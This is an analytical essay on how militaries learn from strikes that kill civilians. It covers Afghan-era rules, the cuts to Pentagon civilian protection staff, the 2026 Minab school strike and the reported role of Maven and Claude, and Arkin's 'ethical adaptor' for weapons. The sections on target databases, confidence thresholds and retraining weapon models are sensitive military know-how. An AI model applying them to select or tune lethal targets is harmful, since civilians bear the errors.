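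1.51 × 1.28 ≈ 1.93

Civilian casualties caused by Afghan forces had almost doubled in two years, mostly because troops fired mortars, rockets and grenades in populated areas. Kolenda and colleagues conclude that ISAF started too late to teach its partners what it had learned. The Afghan government had set up its own tracking team, which counted around 2,000 casualties caused by Afghan forces in 2015 but had no way to receive complaints from the public.

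A reviewer should therefore add up the harm from every kind of operation, including those by partner forces, not only the kind that the new rule covers. The reviewer should also check how units use exemptions. If a rule restricts air strikes except in self-defence, for example, units may start to describe more of their strikes as self-defence. The redefinition of "troops in contact" after Kunduz suggests that ISAF had encountered this problem.

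### Did the rules cost soldiers' lives?

Many troops thought the rules were too restrictive. One soldier told the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* that the military "makes us lions and feeds us raw meat", then puts the lions in a cage. Soldiers and Marines worried most about delays in getting air support. Others objected that insurgents they had to let go might later kill their comrades.

The best-known case was an ambush at Ganjgal, in Kunar province, on 8 September 2009. For two hours a patrol called for support that did not come. Five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died. Members of the patrol believed the new rules had kept support away. Army investigators instead blamed poor planning and failures of leadership at the command post, which did not redirect aircraft from another operation. The directive allowed air strikes in such a situation. But misunderstood rules can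 still do harm, and Petraeus thought some units had introduced too many layers of approval.

Kolenda and colleagues reply that US deaths rose steeply as the number of US troops roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, but that 60 per cent of the troops killed by the enemy in 2010 died from improvised bombs or suicide attacks. In ground engagements, where a refusal to send aircraft would matter most, they found 7 per cent fewer deaths per soldier deployed in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive.

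That comparison leaves out the disputed years. The same rate rose by 19 per cent between 2006 and 2010, then fell by 22 per cent by 2012. The authors attribute the rise to the arrival of new troops in Taliban strongholds such as Helmand and Kandahar. A critic could instead blame McChrystal's rules, since the rate peaked while they were in force and fell after Petraeus revised them. Both explanations fit the yearly figures. Choosing between them would require comparing similar units in similar places under stricter and looser versions of the rules.

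Leaving out deaths from planted bombs also assumes that the rules did not affect them. The rules could have contributed to those deaths if troops spared more of the men who planted the bombs, or patrolled on foot where they would once have called in aircraft. They could also have prevented some if residents who had not lost relatives were more willing to report where the bombs were.

Kolenda and colleagues have "high confidence" that the reforms did not make troops less safe, though Kolenda and Reid had helped to develop those reforms. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that a large and lasting increase in troop deaths from ground engagements is unlikely. They do not rule out some additional deaths in 2009 and 2010. The evidence on civilian deaths is clearer. The number of civilians killed by international forces fell by 41 per cent from 2010 to 2012, after Petraeus had reassured troops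 about self-defence and demanded more certainty before other strikes.

### A stricter standard for drone strikes

In May 2013, President Obama announced a similar but stricter rule for drone strikes outside war zones. Officials could approve a strike only if they had "near certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. In one respect, the rule was easier to adopt than ISAF's directives. These strikes were seldom needed to rescue troops under fire, so officials who were unsure could usually wait.

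Paul Lushenko, Sarah Kreps and Shyam Raman compared drone strikes in Pakistan before and after the change and concluded that the stricter standard had reduced civilian deaths. But both strikes and reported civilian deaths had been falling there since about 2010. A convincing estimate has to compare deaths after 2013 with the number expected if that decline had continued, not just with the earlier average. It also has to rely largely on press reports from districts that few journalists could enter.

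Near certainty describes what officials believe when they approve a strike. In January 2015, a US drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom surveillance had not detected. Site visits like Khan and Gopal's in Iraq could show how often officials are wrong in such beliefs.

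## Getting the lesson to those who choose targets

Armed forces can investigate a mistake thoroughly and still make similar ones in the next campaign. In 2015, a US gunship fired for more than an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that human and technical errors led the crew to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. Less than two years later, in one week in March 2017, US strikes killed about 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 in a school full of displaced families and more than 100 in the building that collapsed in west Mosul, according to Allam's investigation for the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. These strikes had different causes, so no single reform after Kunduz would have prevented them all. But analysts told ProPublica that the Pentagon tends to promise reform after each disaster and then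 let oversight slip until the next one.

A lesson outlasts a campaign only if someone stays in post to pass it on, which is why the shrinking of the casualty-tracking team in Afghanistan mattered. Staff also need records of earlier strikes, because an officer on a one-year posting cannot see a pattern that takes five years to appear. The lesson has to change the target database itself, because an analyst preparing a list in a hurry will open that rather than a report on a strike in another country. Finally, someone must be required to check, because commanders will probably skip an optional check when they are short of time, which is also when mistakes are most likely.

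### The programme of 2022

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme was supposed to keep this work going between wars. About 200 people were assigned to it, roughly 30 of them in the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a coordinating office near the Pentagon. Others worked with the commanders who ran operations, starting with Central Command (responsible for the Middle East), Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command.

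Former staff told ProPublica that as soon as the order to plan for a war with Iran arrived, probably months ahead, they would have mapped where ordinary Iranians lived and how they moved around. They would also have checked and updated the no-strike list. Such a check should find changes like a school opening in an old military building.

The programme could also carry lessons from one strike to the next. Wes Bryant, who linked the Center with special operations commanders, recalls that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at mistaken strikes that had harmed civilians, and used the findings to require changes. Bradley led the Joint Special Operations Command, so he could impose the lessons he learned. But this arrangement depends on the officer. Bryant had regarded Bradley as a model, but Bradley later defended a second strike on a suspected drug boat that killed survivors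 of the first strike.

The programme had little time to produce results, and nobody has shown that it reduced civilian deaths. Some current and former staff say it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran.

### From ten people to one

Former staff said about 90 per cent of the programme had gone by early 2026, which would leave around 20 of the 200 posts. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the Pentagon refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Staff who arrived for the campaign would have had little time for mapping, which takes months.

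Drawing on an unreleased Pentagon report, Turse (2026) writes in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining nine may not investigate major cases such as the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon cannot formally close the Center without Congress's approval. Bryant, who was forced out in the cuts and now vocally criticizes them, says the Center exists mostly on paper.

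In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, described the department's civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive". ProPublica reports that department leaders had also "withheld access" to the tools that track whether the programme's measures are in place. Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the cuts were potentially illegal. The inspector general's finding does not show how many people died because much of the work had stopped.

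The Pentagon still publishes a count of the civilians its operations kill, which was 153 for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). One strike on a migrant detention centre in Yemen in April 2025 killed at least 61 people, which would be 40 per cent of the total if the Pentagon included them. The count ends before the war with Iran, and it leaves out everyone who died in US air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If a military does not count such deaths as civilian harm, it has no reason to ask how to avoid more of them.

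While it was losing staff, the Center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, Turse reports. Such a tool could plausibly help with clerical work, such as matching an allegation to a strike log. But nine people would have to work almost four and a half times as fast as before to do the work of 40. Software also cannot search records that the Center no longer keeps, or give its staff permission to examine a case. If the assistant also drafts conclusions, staff have to check them against evidence from outside the military, which takes up time the tool is supposed to save.

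The Pentagon has said little in public to defend the cuts. It did not answer ProPublica's questions in March 2026, and later said only that it would reply to the lawmakers directly. Hegseth has made "lethality" the priority and says guardrails hinder combat forces. Critics of the programme argue more fully that the law of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who have to adapt quickly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a hearing in 2025 that he was committed to making the programme's ideas "part of our culture", which implies that ordinary officers could do the work without a large separate staff.

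Both arguments have some merit. Petraeus thought that units in Afghanistan had added too many layers of approval, and a specialist staff can let everyone else treat protecting civilians as somebody else's job. But much of the programme staff's work, such as mapping towns and updating lists, happens long before a strike and need not slow a commander down. Also, the ordinary procedures were in force in Minab and did not protect the school.

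### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

There is strong evidence that the United States caused the harm. The research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of June, the US government had still not officially admitted causing the harm, according to Airwars (2026).

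How the school became a target is less certain. Anyone with satellite images can check how the building changed, as a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did. But the only sources on what happened inside the US military are anonymous officials and press accounts of the inquiry. Much of the detail comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

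| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2013 | Public maps marked the building, formerly part of the base, as a school | Maps and visual investigations |
| 2015–2016 | The school gained separate entrances | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | It had an outdoor play area | Google Earth |
| 2019 | A US analyst recorded that the site had changed, in a tool with no link to the official target database | Press account of the inquiry |
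| Before the strike | Central Command set the target coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | At least two missiles hit the school | Witnesses |

The analyst had noticed the change, but the official database still listed the building as a naval facility. People reviewed the building several times, and nobody corrected the entry. A US official gave the Associated Press (AP) a similar account, saying an analyst had identified the school years earlier but the information had not spread through the military and intelligence agencies.

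The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem is older than the Iran war and the current administration. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors warned about long-standing deficiencies.

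The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

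Newer pictures might not have been enough, because somebody still had to look at them and ask what the building was for. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area were already there.

### The warnings and the human approval

The New York Times, CNN and Reuters reported in March that outdated intelligence had contributed to the strike. The Times reported it first, KSL republished CNN's version as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, and Reuters (2026) relied on two sources of its own. The reports may share sources, so they are not fully independent, but no official has publicly offered a different explanation for a mistaken US strike.

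In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* cites three sources who say that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders allegedly bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

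If that is right, better information systems would have solved only half the problem. The people choosing targets never received the analyst's note, but they did receive a general warning that the data was old. This is also the reverse of automation bias, since people ignored an automated prompt to check.

Commanders had other chances to catch the mistake. Intelligence agencies can vet targets, an optional step that exists for cases like this. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting. A reviewer who checked the school's entry only against the same old data would have found nothing wrong.

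A rough calculation suggests how much work a proper check would have taken. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that an analyst needs 30 minutes (an invented figure) to compare one target with a recent image and a public map:

1,000 × ½ hour = 500 hours

Central Command's civilian protection team once had ten people, who could have checked the opening targets in a little over six eight-hour days. Some sites would have taken much longer, and all 13,000 targets in the campaign would have taken the same team about 81 working days. But the opening targets were fixed buildings, and planners had probably been preparing for the war for months, so the shortage of time on the first day resulted largely from earlier decisions.

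Old data and ignored warnings also matter legally, because attackers must take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take them. The school was easy to recognise from public sources, since it had its own website and maps had labelled it for more than a decade.

### Did Maven choose the school?

Critics quickly suspected AI because the Maven Smart System played a large part in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points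 of interest but does not directly create targets.

No public evidence shows that either of them picked out the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that, based on the New York Times' reporting, the attack did not necessarily involve the functions that use Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. These sources may have an interest in protecting the software, but the building's history supports them. The wrong label was in the official database years before the war, and any software that read the entry would have inherited the error. Lavender's mistakes in Gaza were different, because the software itself inferred that someone was a militant.

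Maven could still have contributed by letting the military prepare targets faster than people could re-check them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require records of when each step in the school's case happened, which only the inquiry has.

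### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. An Iranian spokesman said early on that rescuers could not yet identify about 40 per cent of the bodies because of the force of the explosions, which helps to explain the range. Iran had also shut down the internet, and Amnesty International UK reports that its researchers could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families. NPR's March report, on Michigan Public (2026), and a September report from Minab in The Philadelphia Inquirer give two of the figures below.

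| Who gave the figure | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, quoted by Reuters | March | 150 students |
| NPR | March | At least 165 civilians, many of them children |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | March | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, quoted by Airwars | April | 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers |
| A banner at the school | September | 120 students and 26 staff, with three more children never found |
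| Airwars | October | At least 157, including 123 children |

The highest figure probably counts some people twice. The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone who died, so adding 14 teachers to it would make the total too high. The prosecutor's 156 also includes seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus.

Airwars has the best-supported count because its researchers matched names from many sources and grouped them into families. Its count of 123 children also equals the 120 students on the banner plus the three whose bodies nobody found. The remaining differences between counts hardly affect the military lesson, but the names matter to the families. As of July, no official list of the dead had settled the question, according to an AP reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

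### Who received the findings

The US military learned quickly what had gone wrong. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Within a week, according to Cohen's sources, analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Evidence was already emerging that old data was at least partly to blame.

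In a third stage, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency normally study all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said this happens after almost every noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July. The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025, the agency's third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

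A US official gave CNN another explanation, saying the case was serious enough to need an independent inquiry by someone outside Central Command, and that this inquiry replaced the third stage. The official said the inquiry had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The history of the database makes that believable. One of Cohen's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time.

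The independent investigator reported to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources say the command then "locked down" the service members' interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read them while others were still choosing targets in Iran. By early April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. Even if a third were struck in the first week, more than 8,000 were struck after the military's own checks had pointed to the cause. Some of those targets may have had equally old files. Central Command might have quietly ordered re-checks in that time, but nobody has said so publicly.

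An inquiry has good reason to keep its interviews confidential, because witnesses may stop talking if their words reach colleagues or lawyers. But the people choosing targets only needed to be told not to attack a building whose record is more than a few years old until someone has looked at a recent picture. A commander can send that instruction within a day, without sharing the interviews, naming anybody or deciding who was at fault.

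The public has received even less. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month Trump, who had first blamed Iran, conceded that a US mistake was "possible" but doubted that any report could be conclusive. By late September the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the later changes address the causes the investigator found.

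### What changed in Maven

The military did change how it checks targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The article is a short summary of Bloomberg's reporting, so the details deserve some caution. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which builds the software, made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command added more publicly available information to show civilian activity around a target. It also tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

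These changes fit the reported causes well. A comparison with a public map would very probably have identified the school in Minab. Software can also spread a lesson quickly. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a change can reach all of them without waiting for a training course. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), which should leave fewer places for a note to get lost. This reach is also a risk, because a faulty check would mislead every user at once.

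In this correction, journalists and military investigators found the cause, and officials decided what to change. The software can repeat the new check thousands of times without fatigue, but people must review what it flags, and commanders still decide whether to strike.

The earlier warnings failed at that last step. Commanders who bypassed an alert in February could bypass a better one, and may find it easier if the new software produces many more alerts. A binding rule would do more. For example, Maven could block a planned target from being passed on until an analyst had entered the date of the latest image and the building's present use. A commander could override the block only by signing a written reason. This would delay some attacks and miss a few brief opportunities, so urgent targets might need a shorter check. The delay would matter little for a building that has stood in the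 same place for decades.

Brian Hudson goes further in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticising the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause in all attacks would be hard to justify to troops under fire, but pausing only the planned attacks that share the suspected cause of the harm would be much easier to justify. After Minab, that would have meant pausing planned attacks on buildings with old files.

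### If the database stays wrong

Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. An analyst may reject a target because Maven has flagged it as a clinic, while the official entry still lists it as a barracks. Another command, or a system that does not use Maven, could later rely on that entry.

As an invented example, suppose that the database lists 100 civilian buildings as military, that planners in each campaign consider all of them, and that the new check catches 90 per cent of the errors. Ten buildings get through in the first campaign. If nobody corrects the entries, the second campaign starts with the same 100 errors, and ten get through again. If analysts correct every error they catch, only ten wrong entries remain, and on average one gets through. The gain is smaller if the check misses the same buildings every time, for instance village schools that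 appear on no public map. To catch those errors, somebody has to find a new source of information.

Public sources also have gaps. The school in Minab was easy to identify because it had a website and a label on the map. A family that has moved into an empty warehouse will not post that online, and an internet shutdown like Iran's cuts off new information just when people start to flee. An enemy could also label a real military site as a school. Central Command's analysts therefore have to treat a public label as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

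Even a correct classification does not reveal who is present. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released a second review. Shabibi also studied Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. The same secrecy would prevent anyone from checking whether the changes of 2026 have worked.

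Without waiting for another war, an inspector with access could draw 200 entries at random from the target database, compare each with a recent image, and count how many are wrong. Repeating this with a new sample six months later would show whether the number is falling. The inspector could also check how often an analyst corrected the official entry after Maven raised a flag, and how often a commander struck the target anyway. The entry for the building in Minab should be one of the first the inspector checks.

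## Building correction into the weapon

A weapon could in principle do some of the work that people failed to do at Minab, by checking what each attack did and becoming more cautious when the result was worse than expected. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam built a prototype of this kind at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It used a software variable that stood in for guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission (Arkin and Ulam, 2009, *An ethical adaptor*).

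The adaptor ran only in simulation, and no armed force is known to have fielded it. It is still instructive because its designers had to specify in numbers which harm should restrict a weapon's use and by how much.

### How the adaptor calculated guilt

A longer account by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, sets out the steps. Before firing, the robot forecasts the damage. Afterwards it estimates the actual damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It counts civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property, and adds guilt for any of them if

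d − d̂ > t

Here d is the observed damage, d̂ is the forecast damage and t is a tolerance the designers choose. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, one casualty more than forecast is enough to add guilt. Criticism from human operators can also add guilt.

To decide how much to add, the designers adapted a psychological model that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. They used it to calculate an amount instead of a probability:

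guilt added = a × (β − θ)

β is the seriousness of the event, which the software calculates as a weighted sum of four counts, with an adjustment for operators' criticism. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission. The factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important. It was 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths counted half as much on the most important missions as on the least important.

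| What the software counts | Weight in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed | 25 |

In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrolled between two areas where it had orders to attack enemy fighters. It carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It dropped a bomb on the first target after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the robot's sensors detected a badly damaged building. The software treated each forecast as wrong by one step:

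0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each class of weapon had its own threshold, with the lowest for the most destructive. The guilt value of 57.75 was above the threshold for bombs, so the software disabled them for the rest of the mission. The robot attacked the second target with a missile and again killed more civilians than forecast. Its guilt value reached the maximum of 100, and the software switched off every weapon, though the robot could still fly reconnaissance.

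The value can only rise during a mission. After it reaches the maximum, the robot stays disarmed until people have reviewed its conduct. An operator can override the restriction, but must accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the override for a robot that refuses to fire. Two people have to approve it, and the system notifies military lawyers.

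Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked, but guilt would depend on the forecasts whatever numbers they chose. The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from errors in the forecasts. If the robot had forecast 20 civilian deaths, had permission to cause them and then killed 20 civilians, the comparison would have shown no excess and added no guilt. A force that raised its limits, as Israel did in October 2023, would therefore lower its weapons' guilt values without making any attack safer.

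The team had designed a post-mission review to turn mistakes into new prohibitions for later missions, but had not built it. The working prototype could make a robot stop, but could not use that robot's mistakes to restrict the next one.

### Three attacks with invented numbers

The example below uses the simulation's weights and a mission of medium importance, but the attacks and weapon thresholds are invented. The robot loses its bombs when its guilt value passes 30, its missiles when the value passes 60 and its gun when the value reaches 100. The robot forecasts no civilian deaths in any of the attacks, and each forecast it finds to be wrong counts as one step of error.

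| Attack | Weapon | Civilians killed | Deaths detected | Guilt added | Total | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Truck on a road | Bomb | 2 | 2 | 0.75 × (2 + 50) = 39 | 39 | Bombs |
| 2. House | Missile | 4 | 0 | 0 | 39 | Nothing |
| 3. Parked car | Missile | 3 | 3 | 0.75 × (3 + 50) = 39.75 | 78.75 | Missiles |

The second attack killed the most people, but it added nothing to the robot's point total because the four victims were under a roof and the robot did not count them. Counting their deaths would have added 40.5 points, bringing the total to 79.5, and the robot would have lost its missiles before the third attack. It would then have had only its gun to use against the parked car, which might have spared the people nearby.

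The number of points added also depends on the mission's importance. On a mission of high military necessity, the first attack would have added 26 points, too few for the bombs to be withdrawn.

The adaptor also responds the same way whatever went wrong. Taking away the bombs helps if the blast was larger than expected. It does little if the software mistook civilians for fighters, because the weapon can still shoot people it misidentifies. Such mistakes were common in Afghanistan, so this is a serious gap. If the software goes on classifying the dead as fighters, the adaptor adds no guilt.

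### The governor, which blocks attacks beforehand

The adaptor had a companion, the "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control system and its weapons, and checks each proposed attack in this order:

1. Is the identification of the target certain enough? If not, the robot can move or wait to get a better view.
2. Does any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement apply? A single one blocks the attack.
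3. Do the robot's orders require this attack? Permission alone is not enough.
4. Is there a combination of weapon, aim and release point that keeps civilian harm acceptable for a target of this importance? If there are several, the software looks for the least harmful one likely to destroy the target.

In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside its permitted area. The control system ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property, and reported the reason to the human commander. The rule protected the place, so it would not have applied if the same people had gathered in a field. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

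Unlike the adaptor, the governor can prevent the first death, but it depends entirely on what its designers and data suppliers knew in advance. At Minab, a governor would have found the building listed as a naval facility and allowed the strike. An adaptor could have reacted afterward, but only if someone had entered the information that the dead were schoolchildren. Both designs also needed a robot that could tell fighters from civilians, which was an unsolved problem when they were proposed.

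### What became of the project

The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, less than any of Arkin's earlier grants from the Defense Department. The final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), states that the project met all its goals. It also includes a survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and members of the public, in which 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier and 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. When *Communications of the ACM* asked whether the military would use the system, Arkin replied that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback".

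Arkin then looked for other uses, and in *Moral Emotions for Robots* hoped to add compassion and remorse to robots that care for children or old people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project funded by the National Science Foundation that continued this work.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), later awarded seven contracts for ways to score how well autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms. It specified that the programme would not design algorithms for the weapons. One contract went to Lockheed Martin, whose engineers worked with Arkin on *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues). The paper proposes a readiness score based on a weapon's legal and ethical performance in simulated missions.

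The idea of artificial guilt has also spread beyond weapons. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for networks of AI systems that adds up small departures from set norms. They call the total "mechanical guilt". They compare the filter with Arkin's governor, but it is closer to the adaptor, which also kept a running total. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) addresses the problem of arbitrary weights by basing the strength of a guilt-like training signal on published research on human brains and behaviour, and tests the signal on simulated agents that have to cooperate. Neither paper concerns the choice of military targets.

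### Four ways to correct a present-day weapon

Arkin's robots followed rules that a person could read. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan advised against machine learning whose results nobody can inspect, and did not want a weapon to learn during a mission. The operator would hear about every change before the next mission. Many current systems recognise objects with models trained on large sets of images, so there may be no single rule to rewrite when a model mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher.

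A force can still correct such a weapon in four ways. The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that someone already knows the cause or, in the last case, suspects a pattern.

| Change | Who has to notice the harm | Information the system needs | Time | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update target data or the no-strike list | Anyone who knows what the place is, such as a resident or an analyst | Location, present use and date | Hours to days | Whether every weapon has loaded the entry, and whether it covers the whole site |
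| Raise the confidence threshold | Investigators who can compare many attacks | Scores for objects whose identity people have confirmed | Days to weeks | Wrong attacks and missed targets, in each kind of terrain |
| Retrain the model | Investigators who establish who or what the weapon hit | Recorded images with the true identity attached | Weeks to months | Everything the model does |
| Withdraw the model | Anyone who sees a pattern and can reach a commander | Which version each weapon was using | Hours, if the weapons are within reach | Whatever replaces it |

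Correcting the data is the simplest change, and a correct entry for the school in Minab might have been enough to prevent that strike. An analyst can enter a correction within minutes. But an autonomous weapon may carry its own copy of the data and be at sea or in a forward depot, and the correction has no effect until somebody loads it onto the weapon. Lists of places also do little to protect people who move around, such as a farmer on a tractor.

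For moving targets, a force can set the weapon to require more certainty before it attacks. The recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks only objects that score above a threshold. Suppose a weapon scans 100 missile launchers and 900 tractors (all the numbers here are invented). At a threshold of 80 it attacks 90 launchers and 18 tractors, while at 95 it attacks 70 launchers and three tractors. Raising the threshold spares 15 tractors and their drivers but misses 20 more launchers.

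Staff cannot determine where to set the threshold from one confirmed mistake. They need scores for many vehicles of known identity, including those the weapon passed over. Raising the threshold also doesn't prevent mistakes that the software makes with great confidence. If the tractor that the weapon hit had scored 99, the weapon would still attack it with the threshold at 95. How to handle such uncertainty remains unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that the subject generated significant discussion when lawyers and engineers met in May 2025.

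Retraining can correct confident mistakes, but it requires the most from investigators. They have to match the weapon's last images with the true identity of whatever it hit, then collect many similar examples, because a model learns little from a single picture of a tractor. The labels must come from people who did not rely on the weapon's classification. US forces at Tokhar first recorded dead villagers as fighters, and retraining a model on that report would have taught it to attack villagers with more confidence.

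Learning to recognise one thing can also make a model worse at recognising another. After retraining, testers have to run the old tests again as well as the new one, and commanders have to find out what the weapon now does, because what they knew about it before the update may no longer be true. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon.

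Withdrawing a model requires the least information, since a commander can do it before anyone understands the fault. It also weakens the force the most, because the force loses the weapon until it has a replacement. Restoring the previous version is quick, but may bring back errors the newer one had fixed. For weapons that are hard to reach, designers could give the software an expiry date, so that it will not attack after 30 days unless somebody renews its authorisation. That would limit how long a bad model stays in use, but might also disable weapons in a besieged garrison that has lost its communications.

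Faster programming shortens only part of the work of correcting a weapon. In September 2026 the Pentagon put new procedures for AI-assisted software development into effect (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If engineers can write a fix in an afternoon, most of the remaining delay will come from establishing whom the weapon killed and from retesting it.

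### One fix reaches every copy, and so does one error

Shared software gives machines an advantage in correction. Human crews have to be taught one by one. Some forget, some may resent a new rule or go back to old habits, and they all take what they have learned with them when they leave. International forces in Afghanistan, for example, passed on too little of what they had learned to their Afghan partners. Engineers who correct a shared model can send the correction to every weapon that uses it, and it will stay in place.

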